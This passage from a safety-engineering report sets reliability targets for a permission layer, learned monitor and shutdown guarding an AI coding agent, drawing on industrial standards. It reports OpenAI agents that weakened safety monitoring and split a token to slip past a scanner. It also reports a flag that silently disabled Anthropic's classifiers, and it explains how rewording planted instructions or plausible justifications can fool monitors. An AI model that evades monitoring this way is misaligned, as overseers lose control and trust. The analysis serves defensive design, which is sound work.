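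The cause was a configuration flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". About 50,000 people had access through the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The great majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors lacked screening that could stop a malicious applicant. It thought such a person could probably have been hired, for instance to do red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

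In the October 2024 entry of its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that some partners would need looser safeguards and that careful vetting would compensate. A later Anthropic document describes manual checks on users whose access the classifiers do not restrict, covering their organisation's legitimacy and information security. The flag gave contractors an exemption that Anthropic had not planned for, without the checks that were supposed to accompany it.

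After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

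That conclusion is reasonable, but the review was weakest on the red-teaming conversations, where Anthropic thought an attacker was most likely to have been. Staff read 30 of the roughly 378 marked conversations that came from red-teaming. If 36 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have had nearly a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them. How reliable the rest of the review is depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the raw conversations, which the flag had not affected.

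The discovery also led Anthropic to revise an earlier safety finding. Anthropic had published its first risk report under the current policy in February 2026, while the gap was open, and later said that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has now corrected the report's rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It added that the episode pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is right, because the fault went unnoticed for eleven months, which suggests a problem with the checks as well as with the flag.

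Nothing in this account suggests that the classifiers were faulty. The failure was in coverage, so tests of their detection rate could have kept giving excellent results. In fault-tree terms, the flag was a cut set with one member, because it removed both the protection and the means of discovering that the protection was gone. If blocking and logging had had separate switches, turning off blocking alone would have filled the logs with conversations that the classifiers flagged but that were not blocked.

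Anthropic could also have caught the gap by comparing the number of exchanges the models served each day with the number the classifiers examined. The platforms handled an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the two counts would have differed by roughly that amount from the start. This check needs no judgement about content, but it works only if the count of exchanges served comes from somewhere the flag cannot affect, such as the servers that run the model. The coding-agent company can likewise compare the number of commands in the database's own record with the number of verdicts in the monitor's.

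A second incident on the same platforms shows that a fast response time can be misleading. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks, so sensing took up almost all of the time to stop.

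### The conditions for a reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such components since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a study for the U.S. Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data or equipment. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking: programs must not be able to bypass it, they must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The table applies these conditions to the protections described so far.

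| Protection | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database key without the right to delete | Yes, if the agent can reach no other key | Yes, if the agent cannot change its own rights | The rule is; the database software behind it is not |
| Learned classifier that checks commands before they run | Yes, if every route passes through it | Partly | No |
| Learned monitor that reads records afterwards | No, because the action has already happened | Partly | No |
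| A model's assessment of its own conversation | No, for the same reason | No, because the model under review gives the verdict | No |

Whether the agent can avoid a learned monitor depends on the ordinary software around it. Engineers can put the classifier on the only route to the database as securely as a simple rule. Anthropic's gap and the 51 unauthorised actions that never reached the classifier in the stress test both resulted from a failure to route every action through the monitor.

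Tampering with a conventional program means changing its code, settings or stored rules, and access controls can prevent that. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A learned monitor can also be tampered with through the text it reads, because a plausible explanation of why a deletion is safe can change its verdict while its code stays the same.

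The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode receives the user's requests and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes anything the agent has written to justify those commands, along with the files and web pages it has read, in which an outsider might have planted instructions. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at detecting when the agent oversteps. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to judge. However, without the removed text, the classifier sometimes cannot determine whether the agent looked up or invented the name of something it is about to delete.

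OpenAI made the opposite choice for its internal monitor, which reads everything, including the agent's reasoning. That reasoning can reveal a bad purpose behind a harmless-looking command, but it can also mislead the monitor, which is not a risk for a classifier that sees only commands. The coding-agent company could have its permission layer read only commands and its monitor read everything, so that the two are less likely to fail for the same reason.

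No current learned monitor meets Anderson's condition on size, because the weights of these monitors are as opaque as those of the agent's model. Tests can estimate a monitor's error rate, but the condition was meant to rule out errors altogether.

A design can still keep most of the benefit by separating the learned classifier from a small conventional program around it. The program receives every command, sends it to the classifier, waits up to a set time for a verdict, refuses the command if no clear verdict arrives, and records what happened. This program can satisfy all three conditions. It guarantees that no command runs without a verdict, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether the verdict is right. The company should designate the two components separately, because the program needs analysis and the classifier needs testing.

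### Values to fix in the preliminary design

At this stage the company has not chosen the monitor's model or alarm threshold, but it can already set bounds that any choice must meet. Designers are most likely to postpone the bound on the false-alarm rate, but that rate can force them to redo the rest of the design.

Suppose each task takes 20 commands, which makes four million a year. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the monitor would wrongly flag 16,000 of them, or 44 a day. In auto mode, the agent just has to retry after a false alarm, but in this company's design a false alarm triggers the shutdown, and a named person has to restart the agent. Nobody would put up with 44 shutdowns a day, so someone would probably raise the threshold until the alarms stopped.

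The company could instead send the monitor only those commands that change or export more than 100 records, counted over the whole task. If one command in 50 meets that condition, the same false-alarm rate produces 320 false alarms a year, a little under one a day. The monitor would not examine an error that affects 30 customers, so the company has to estimate how many of its 20 yearly demands are too small to reach the monitor.

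With that settled, the illustrative design values look like this.

| Value | Permission layer | Monitor | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every route to the database, with no other key in the agent's reach | 99% of hazardous commands | Every session, key and program belonging to the agent |
| Success when invoked | Refuses all deletions by rule | Detects 93% | Disconnects in time after 98% of alarms |
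| False alarms | Each costs the agent a retry | At most one a day | None apart from the monitor's and lost heartbeats |
| Time allowed | 0.1 seconds, before the two-second wait begins | 0.1 seconds to receive the command and 1.5 to decide | 0.3 seconds |
| State on failure | Refuse all writes and exports | Hold the agent's commands | Disconnected until a named person restarts the agent |

Together, the monitor and the shutdown may fail on at most one demand in 10. Multiplying 0.99, 0.93 and 0.98 gives a success rate of 0.90, which only just meets this limit. If the best monitor available detects 89% of hazardous commands, as auto mode did with the planted ones, the pair would still fail on 11 demands in 100 even with perfect coverage and an instant shutdown, so improving those alone could not meet the limit. The company would have to find a better monitor, claim less credit for this one,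 or change the agent's task so that fewer commands need judging.

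## How reliable each component must be

The company allows the monitor and the shutdown together to fail on at most one demand in 10. That limit is their share of the target for all the protections, which is one failure in 1,000 demands. The target depends on how much harm the company tolerates.

### From tolerable harm to a failure probability

In the simplest case the calculation is a single division:

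allowed probability of failure on demand = tolerable harmful outcomes per year ÷ demands per year

For the coding agent, 0.02 ÷ 20 = 0.001. This assumes that every failure does harm, but designers can also allow for failures that end well. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, do so for a BMW system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams, with numbers they picked for clarity rather than realism. In their example, a car that has stopped between two lanes partly blocks the way about once in every 50 hours of driving. A system that did not react would always hit it, and one such collision in ten would kill someone. If the designers allow this scenario one death in a billion hours, then

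allowed probability of failure on demand = 0.000000001 ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.0000005

or one in two million. Werling and colleagues take a figure that low as an early sign that the design needs redundant sensors.

Sometimes no design the team could build would meet the allowed failure rate. In another example from Werling and colleagues, the planned sensors can't realistically meet the rate for automatic lane changes, so the team drops the feature. The coding-agent company can similarly avoid an unachievable requirement by having the agent work on a copy of the database. Werling and colleagues also treat each hazard's share of the total risk as provisional, and expect to move shares between hazards as they learn how well the system performs.

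### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups failure probabilities into four safety integrity levels. These are the bands for protections that rarely have to act:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between one in 100 and one in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between one in 1,000 and one in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 |
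| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 |

A value on a boundary belongs to the less demanding level, so one failure in 100 counts as level 1. The level applies to a whole safety function. Lundteigen (2024) writes in *Perspectives on AI and safety instrumented systems* that such a function in the process industry usually has three parts, for instance a pressure gauge, a controller and a shutdown valve, and that its level comes from the hazard and risk analysis.

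For hardware, engineers can use wear-out records to calculate whether a function falls within its band. For software, Werling and colleagues point out that there is no broadly accepted statistical way to validate reliability. The level instead determines which development methods engineers use, and higher levels require more laborious ones. Software that meets level 3 has had more scrutiny than software that meets level 1, but no measurements show that it fails a hundred times less often.

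"Rarely" means no more than once a year, and the coding agent's protections face 20 demands a year. For protections used more often than that, IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 covers rates from one per million hours to one per 100,000 hours. The company's 0.02 harmful outcomes a year is about 2.3 per million hours, which is level 1. Looking up 0.001 in the table above would have given level 2. The two scales agree only at about one demand a year, because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

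The table does apply to the monitor and shutdown, because they face only the hazardous commands that the permission layer lets through, about one every five years. Their allowance of one failure in 10 is just outside level 1.

### Grading by severity instead

Some fields do not set a failure probability for software, on the grounds that it has no usable failure rate. In aviation, the standard DO-178C assigns software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, from A for catastrophic to E for none. Developers must meet 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. A level does not imply a failure rate, so an analyst cannot use it as a probability in a fault tree.

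MIL-STD-882E, the U.S. military's system safety standard, bases its software criticality index on severity and how much control the software has. An index of 1 is the most critical. The table shows part of the index.

| Control the software has | Catastrophic harm | Critical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, and nothing else can intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Acts alone, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 |
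| Needs another component to complete its command | 2 | 3 |
| Only informs a person's decision | 3 | 4 |

An index of 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing, while an index of 4 requires only safety-specific tests. Having the coding agent work on a copy instead of giving it direct write access would move its index down a row, without anyone having to estimate how often the agent errs.

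The original 2006 edition of IEC 62304, a standard for medical-device software, set a blunter rule. Manufacturers had to assume a 100 percent probability that the software would fail and classify it by the harm that could follow. Protections outside the software can lower the class. If the coding-agent company assumed that its monitor always fails, it would be back at ten times its target. The rule would then require the level of care appropriate to a loss of customer records, regardless of the detection rate the monitor's supplier advertised.

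Grading by severity avoids guesswork about software, but it leaves out information a designer needs. A protection that acts 20 times a year gets the same grade as one that acts 20,000 times, and the grade does not show whether two layers of protection are enough. The company can use the numbers to decide which protections to have, and severity to decide how carefully to build them.

A grade from one scheme should not be translated into another. The car standard ISO 26262 sets a grade from A to D based on how often a situation arises, how well people can control it and how severe the harm could be. Its tables give the requirement for the half-blocked lane a B, the second-lowest grade. On IEC 61508's hourly scale, the same requirement amounts to one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is on the border between the two highest levels, 3 and 4.

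### Standards for learned components

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is about AI in safety functions. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, contains its scheme of three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards cover part of the work, and additional methods can supply the rest.
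- **Class III:** no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently.

A single component can have parts in different classes. The ordinary code libraries under a neural network may be class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

The scheme also distinguishes AI by its role. The coding agent's monitor makes automatic decisions inside a safety function. The agent is outside the safety function but affects how often the protections have to act, which TR 5469 gives as an example of an indirect effect. For class III technology, the scheme offers no adequate methods for either role. It allows the ordinary rules only where the AI cannot affect the safety function at all, for example because a sandbox separates them.

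A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this descriptive scheme into requirements. Its first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional protections around AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry from the German standards body DIN. Comments on the part with worked examples closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC. In June, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) still listed the standard as a draft. ELISA also gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for aviation's AI standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

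IEC 61508 is also being revised. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the scope of the draft third edition, which covers class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, class II. For class III, the scope mentions integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software, so a server could have an integrity level while the judgement of the monitor running on it had none. Voting on the draft closed on November 13, 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development.

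The main objection to giving a learned component an integrity level is that nothing would support it. Developers justify the level of conventional software by using methods tried in past projects. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) finds that developers build AI with very different methods, which leaves a gap that other safety arguments have to fill. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI, makes the same recommendations at every integrity level, so a higher level adds no work on the learned component. The first certification that TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed under that guidance covered the management processes of a research centre at Dongfeng, a Chinese carmaker, rather than the reliability of a component.

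Better methods may be developed, but the experts are not sure which. In a talk on TS 22440, exida acknowledges that the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether engineers have yet to discover the crucial ones.

Keeping learned components out also has a downside. A contributor to *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, imagines someday having to defend a decision not to use AI that would have prevented an accident. The contributor also reports a view that rules should be light for risk reduction below level 1, but would still ask such projects for managed requirements, controlled configurations and solid proof that the concept is valid.

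That seems about right for the company's monitor. The objection concerns how high the claimed reliability is, so it has less force against a modest figure. Testers can observe many failures in a monitor that misses one hazardous command in 11, but a conventional program that fails once in 100,000 demands fails too rarely for them to count. A company can therefore use tests to justify crediting a learned component with a factor of ten, and should look elsewhere for the other factor of 100.

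### Dividing the one in 1,000

The company divides its target accordingly, with the stricter limit on the permission layer, which is mostly a fixed rule that engineers can read.

| Part | Allowed probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Permission layer | 0.01 |
| Detection (the command reaches the monitor, which recognises it) | 0.09 |
| Stopping (the shutdown acts in time) | 0.01 |
| Monitor-plus-shutdown chain | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 |
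| All protections together | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 |

The failure probabilities of the two parts of the chain roughly add, because either failure is enough to let the command through. If the two fail independently, the exact figure is 1 − (0.91 × 0.99) = 0.0991, slightly below the sum of 0.10 because both parts sometimes fail on the same demand. The failure probabilities of the two layers multiply, because a command does harm only if it gets past both.

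The company's earlier design values assumed the shutdown would work after 98% of alarms, which used up 0.02 of the chain's allowance and left about 0.08 for detection. But the shutdown is ordinary software and easier to improve than a learned monitor, so the company now requires 99%. With 99% of hazardous commands reaching the monitor, it has to recognise 92% of those instead of 93%. This one-point reduction matters because Anthropic's classifier fell short of both figures.

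Adding failure probabilities and multiplying them depend on very different assumptions. The sum is a safe upper limit however the parts' failures are related, since a chain can never fail more often than the total for its parts. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use a bound of this kind for agents built on language models. They propose one layer to check a plan against the user's intent and the applicable policies, a second to check that the agent may act in its surroundings, and a third to keep its movements within safe limits. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The first layer would reject a plan to enter during rest hours, and the second would block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.

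Each of the three layers catches something the others cannot, so the robot is safe only if all of them work. If each failed 1% of the time, the system could fail up to 3% of the time. Multiplying the three rates would give one failure in a million, which is wrong because it treats the layers as backups for one another.

### Testing the multiplication

For two layers that guard against the same harm, the calculation that always holds is

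probability that both fail = probability that the permission layer fails × probability that the chain fails on a command the permission layer has let through

The company's figure of 0.1 describes how the chain performs on hazardous commands in general. The formula requires the chain's performance on the few that get past the permission layer, and those could be harder for it to handle.

| Share of those commands that the chain misses | Combined probability of failure on demand | Harmful outcomes |
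|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | One in 50 years |
| 20% | 0.002 | One in 25 years |
| 50% | 0.005 | One in 10 years |
| 100% | 0.01 | One in 5 years |

If the chain misses half of them, the result is 0.005, five times the target, although each layer still meets its own limit.

The monitor may plausibly be less reliable on the hazardous commands that the permission layer lets through than on hazardous commands overall. Suppose the permission layer refuses every deletion and export but cannot tell a legitimate overwrite from a destructive one, and destructive overwrites make up one demand in 100. The layer then fails on exactly the one demand in 100 that its limit allows, and every failure is a destructive overwrite. The monitor may recognise 92% of hazardous commands because most are obvious deletions, yet recognise at most half of the destructive overwrites that look like corrections to customers'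 addresses. The chain's average over all hazardous commands would hide this weakness.

The company also can't expect to learn this from experience, because it would probably have replaced the model several times before two hazardous commands got past the permission layer. It has to test the monitor on commands that the permission layer is known to allow.

A shared part can do even more damage. When the permission layer and the monitor both relied on the same policy service, one wrong entry made both fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. If wrong entries affected one demand in 1,000, they alone would use up the whole target and bring the combined figure to about 0.002. IEC says the draft third edition of IEC 61508 includes new requirements on such failures in its part on hardware and systems.

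Cars have the same problem. In a simplified BMW example, three sensors watch for pedestrians and the car brakes if any two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor missed no pedestrians, the second missed one and the third missed two. Assuming the sensors fail independently, Werling and colleagues calculate that the combination fails about once in 90,000 encounters. If fog blinded two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the combination would fail about ten times as often as they calculated.

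### How often separate designs fail together

Engineers had hoped that several teams working independently from one specification would make different mistakes, so that a vote among their programs would be far more reliable than any single program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a classic experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on one million test inputs.

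The individual programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases, such as points that lie on a single line, without copying one another, and their mistakes were often different.

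The experiment is evidence against assuming that versions fail independently, but a second version could still be useful. The published counts imply that two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, whereas independent failures would have coincided on fewer than one. An average single program failed on about 700 in a million, so joint failures were still about 50 times rarer. The students' programs were small and the test inputs random, so neither ratio carries over directly to a monitor for a coding agent.

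Language models are likely to have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

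Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. This is a direct reason not to use one model family as both agent and monitor.

Both studies predate the current models, and ordinary exam questions differ from hazardous commands. The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but the company needs to know how often one model is wrong when another is. Evidence from agents is more relevant, but there is less of it. The incidents in which most of Wang and colleagues' models repeated the same mistake would be a sensible place to look for commands that an agent issues and a monitor built on a similar model approves.

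Human reviewers do not escape the problem either, since Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of the commands that its classifier had missed.

### What separation can buy

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different teams, training data, hardware and types of AI. It says independently trained models are unlikely to err on the same cases, which is more optimistic than the evidence supports. Four kinds of separation matter for the coding agent, and each removes only some of the shared causes of failure.

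| Separation | Shared failure it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Model:** the agent and the monitor come from different suppliers | One supplier's faulty training or update affects both | Mistakes that most models make |
| **Data:** the monitor has its own list of live databases | One wrong entry misleads both protections | A live database that nobody recorded |
| **Infrastructure:** the protections have separate settings, accounts and logs | One setting disables both | A shared cloud provider or network |
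| **Team:** different people write the permission rules and the monitor's tests | One person's mistaken idea of what is harmful | Cases that most people find difficult |

Separate data probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because a second list takes little work and removes a cause of failure that could alone account for all the failures the target allows. Separate infrastructure helps more against silent faults, such as the flag that caused the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, than against outages, because both protections block the agent when they lose contact.

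Using separate models is worthwhile, but the evidence does not justify treating them as independent. Combining different kinds of safeguard, such as a fixed database rule and a learned monitor, should help more. The rule applies however plausibly the agent explains its action, and the monitor may recognise a harmful command that no rule anticipated. An overwrite that looks legitimate can still get past both.

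Experts disagree about how much credit a team can take for separation. TR 5469 allows an argument that redundant networks are free of common-cause failures, supported by testing and simulation. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can feasibly confirm independence, and a simulation can cover only the situations that somebody thought to simulate. ISO 26262 also restricts this credit. As Werling and colleagues explain, it allows redundant channels to have a lower integrity level only if each meets the original safety requirement by itself. A sensor that sometimes misses a pedestrian does not meet that requirement, so each channel keeps the full level.

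Until it has tested the chain on the right commands, the company would do better to assume that the chain misses half of what the permission layer lets through. To meet the target, the permission layer can then fail on at most one demand in 500, since 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. Better deletion rules cannot achieve that if one demand in 100 is an overwrite that the layer cannot judge. The company would have to use a cruder rule, such as refusing every overwrite of more than 100 records until an engineer approves the batch.

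## Reliability arguments from design rules and upkeep

The company now has a failure limit for each protection but has not built any of them, so it needs some other reason to expect that they will meet those limits. The builder of the mixed-oxide plant was in the same position in 2005. It had named its safety systems but had not chosen their parts, so it had no failure rates for those parts. The NRC accepted the systems because of how the builder had promised to design and maintain them.

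### Four commitments in place of failure data

The fuel-plant rules require operators to make severe accidents "highly unlikely" or to reduce their consequences. The rules attach no number to the phrase and let each applicant define it. The builder defined a highly unlikely accident as one to which it had applied enough protections to reduce the likelihood "to an acceptable level". That is nearly circular, because the NRC had to decide what was acceptable. Four commitments gave the definition its content:

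- **Tolerance of any single failure.** The failure of one component must not be enough to cause the accident. The builder planned to achieve this with redundant equipment, independence, separation, and parts that fail in a safe state. For accidental nuclear chain reactions, it used a similar rule called double contingency, which requires at least two unlikely and independent changes to happen at the same time.
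- **Quality assurance.** The builder would follow NQA-1, the nuclear industry's standard for controlling how companies design, buy, build and test safety equipment. Its submissions to the NRC included a quality assurance plan.
- **Industry codes and standards.** Engineers would design each system by the established rules for equipment of its kind.
- **Management measures that detect failures.** When a protection failed, the operator would find out and either repair it or shut the process down.

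Nobody needs a failure probability to make or check these commitments. Codes and quality assurance make bad parts rarer, failure detection limits how long a part stays broken, and single-failure tolerance limits the damage if a part is worse than expected.

The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of an Application* (2000) gives missing data as a reason to require two protections. According to its appendix on likelihood, engineers usually lack firm data on the equipment and procedures that prevent chain reactions. If a plant relied on one control and it was worse than expected, its first failure could cause an accident. With two controls, the operator can discover a bad one when it fails, without having an accident.

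The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. The company expects its permission layer to let one hazardous command through every five years. If the layer actually fails on one demand in 10, it will let through two a year. The monitor should catch most of them, and each alarm about a command that the layer should have refused is evidence that the layer is less reliable than expected. The company would probably have such evidence within a year, whereas without the monitor it would first learn of the problem from a damaged database.

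For the plant's workers and the environment, the builder's argument about likelihood relied entirely on the four commitments. The builder said numerical scores might not suit worker protection, which often depended on workers leaving the area. For people outside the plant's boundary, it promised a further assessment, with a target score of −5, once it had chosen individual parts.

### Credit by type of control

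The score is an exponent of ten, so −2 means one in 100, and adding scores multiplies the probabilities. A total of −5 means that a particular accident happens less than once in 100,000 years. The NRC reached that limit by assuming that the whole industry had about 1,000 possible severe accidents, so that one of them would happen about once a century.

An analyst without failure records can score a protection by its type. The guide gives these probabilities of failure on demand:

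| Type of control | Probability of failure on demand | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally robust passive feature, inherently safe process, or two redundant controls | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | −4 or −5 |
| Single passive feature, or an active device with high availability | 0.001 to 0.0001 | −3 or −4 |
| Single active device, human action with extra support, or human action in routine planned work | 0.01 to 0.001 | −2 or −3 |
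| Human action in response to a rare, unplanned event | 0.1 to 0.01 | −1 or −2 |

A passive feature, such as a vessel too narrow for a chain reaction, works without anything moving or switching, while an active device, such as a level switch that closes a valve, has to sense something and respond.

NRC (2015), a later guide for fuel plants in general, shows how the scores combine with the example of a uranium powder blender. The blender leaks powder onto the floor a few times in the plant's life (−1). Staff clean it up within an hour, or about one ten-thousandth of a year (−4). Enough water to start a chain reaction reaches the floor about once a century (−2). The total is −7, or once in ten million years. If the water instead comes first and stays for eight hours (−3), the total is −6.

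Most of that safety comes from noticing the first failure quickly. If spilled powder could go unnoticed for a year, its duration would score 0 and the total would be −3, which is 100 times the limit.

The NRC staff used the table of control types in their construction review but made some generous adjustments. They scored the ventilation that keeps the plant's sealed boxes at low pressure at −4 or −5, a step better than the table gives an active device with high availability. They judged that the builder's design commitments lowered failure probabilities further, often by a factor of ten or more. They also counted on shorter test intervals later, provided the system could be tested.

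The adjustments could make the difference between passing and failing. For example, an accident might begin once in ten years (−1) and have one highly available device to stop it. The device scores −3 or −4, so the total is −4 or −5, and only −5 meets the target. Extra credit for good management would bring a −4 to the target, but the guide already requires high-quality management for any score better than −1. The staff may therefore have counted some of the same upkeep twice. The two-step licence allowed such generosity because the builder still had to demonstrate the scores before it could operate the plant. A company about to give an AI agent write access has no such second step unless it creates one.

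The NRC's *Qualitative Criteria for Evaluation of Likelihood*, a draft for its reviewers from the same year, warns against using the table mechanically. It tells them not to rely on the type of control alone, because reliability varies widely within a type, for instance among passive controls. Designers have to build reliability in, and upkeep then preserves it. The draft rejects the idea that strict enough upkeep can produce whatever level of reliability one wants.

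### Standard credits in the chemical industry

Chemical engineers use a similar method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that frequency by a standard failure probability for each independent layer of protection. A table in a handbook from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers compares the handbook's standard failure probabilities with the ranges in published and industry data.

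| Protection | Range in published and industry data | Standard credit |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve, which opens when pressure gets too high | 0.1 to 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Rupture disc, which bursts at a set pressure | 0.1 to 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary process control system | 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.1 |

The handbook's values are near the cautious end and are meant only for screening. Its credits for relief valves and rupture discs assume adequate design, inspection and maintenance, and its credit for the control system applies only if that system did not help cause the problem.

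Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* lists general requirements for a protection layer. The layer must be independent of the initiating event and the other layers, and big, fast and strong enough for the job. The company must maintain it, show that it achieves the claimed failure probability, and audit all of this periodically. Because human error rates are hard to estimate and measure, some companies give human actions no credit.

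Accidents show why these conditions matter. In *Are Your Credits Worthy?*, Lay, Long and colleagues (2012), from the U.S. workplace-safety agency OSHA, describe a plant that relied on emergency cooling water for a reactor. When the main cooling failed, staff found the emergency system disconnected, and minutes later the reactor exploded and killed four people. At a refinery, the safety analysis counted an isolation valve as a safeguard, but an operator could reach it only by climbing three 15-foot ladders and walking across a hot pipe. A relief valve gives no protection if someone has closed another valve in the same line, and violations of this kind were among the most common in OSHA's refinery inspections.

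Even experienced analysts get widely different results. Lay and colleagues report a European exercise in which seven well-qualified teams assessed the same imaginary ammonia store. The teams' estimates of frequency and consequences typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Standard credits reduce such disagreement by making analysts use the same numbers, but a shared number can still be wrong for a particular plant.

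### Which premises hold for AI

The nuclear and chemical methods depend on the same argument, which has five premises:

1. The new protection works in the same way as a class of protections that engineers have used for decades.
2. The builder follows codes based on what went wrong with earlier examples, so the new one should be about as reliable as the rest of its class.
3. Upkeep finds failures quickly, and the protection and its surroundings otherwise stay much the same.
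4. Demands arrive without regard to the protection's weak points.
5. Separate protections seldom fail together.

If all five hold, an analyst can assign each protection the failure probability of its class and multiply the results, without records for the individual parts.

The conventional parts of the company's design plausibly belong to a familiar class. Programmers have long used database permissions, timeouts and gateways that disconnect when a signal stops, and they know the usual mistakes. But the company has no table for converting this experience into a failure probability, so its figure of one in 100 for the permission layer is a judgement, though engineers can defend it by reading the rule.

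A learned monitor does not belong to any such class. Tests of a single product, Claude Code's auto mode, gave miss rates from 5.7% to 81%, depending on which dangerous actions the testers used. A cautious value from that range would justify almost no credit for the monitor. Relief-valve data also cover a wide range, but engineers know much of what causes the variation, such as dirty fluid or poor maintenance, and can choose a cautious value that is still useful. The standards for learned components are also still in draft or very general, so following them is weak evidence of reliability.

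The premise about stable surroundings is partly true. A monitor's weights do not corrode, and the same version will behave the same way next year. But the supplier may replace the agent's model three times in that year, and each new model may produce hazardous commands in forms new to the monitor.

The biggest difference is in how demands arise. People can search for weaknesses in a monitor, for example by planting instructions in files that the agent reads and rewording them until something works. An agent can do this too, as OpenAI found when its model split an access token in two to get it past a scanner. In a chemical plant, by contrast, a faulty sensor does not make hot solvent more likely to reach the vessel it monitors.

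If the monitor misses 8% of hazardous commands and each rewording has an independent 8% chance of getting past it, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the monitor stops a determined attacker. The company's design reduces this risk because the first alarm disconnects the agent until a named person restarts it. But the monitor also produces about 320 false alarms a year, and a person who restarts the agent that often may stop checking what caused each alarm, which would let the attacker keep trying.

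The NRC's 2005 draft gives a rule for deciding when shared failures are rare enough to ignore. Analysts may treat two protections as independent if a shared failure is at least 100 times less likely than both failing separately. In the company's case, both would fail separately on one demand in 1,000, so shared causes could make both fail on no more than one in 100,000. A policy service with a few hand-edited entries could not support that claim. According to the NRC, the conditions that almost always break independence include common software, a common source of power or other utilities, and two tasks done by the same person.

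The argument therefore works reasonably well for the permission layer and the shutdown, but badly for the monitor. An analyst cannot assign the monitor a failure probability based on its component type.

### Design rules that carry over

Four of the older fields' practices remain useful because they do not require knowing how often a learned component fails.

Single-failure tolerance is the most valuable of these rules. To apply it, the company must take each hazard separately, assume that one component fails in the worst way, and check whether the others still prevent the harm. This check requires no probability estimates, and it exposes the two weaknesses already described: the policy service that can disable both protections at once, and the overwrites that only the monitor can catch.

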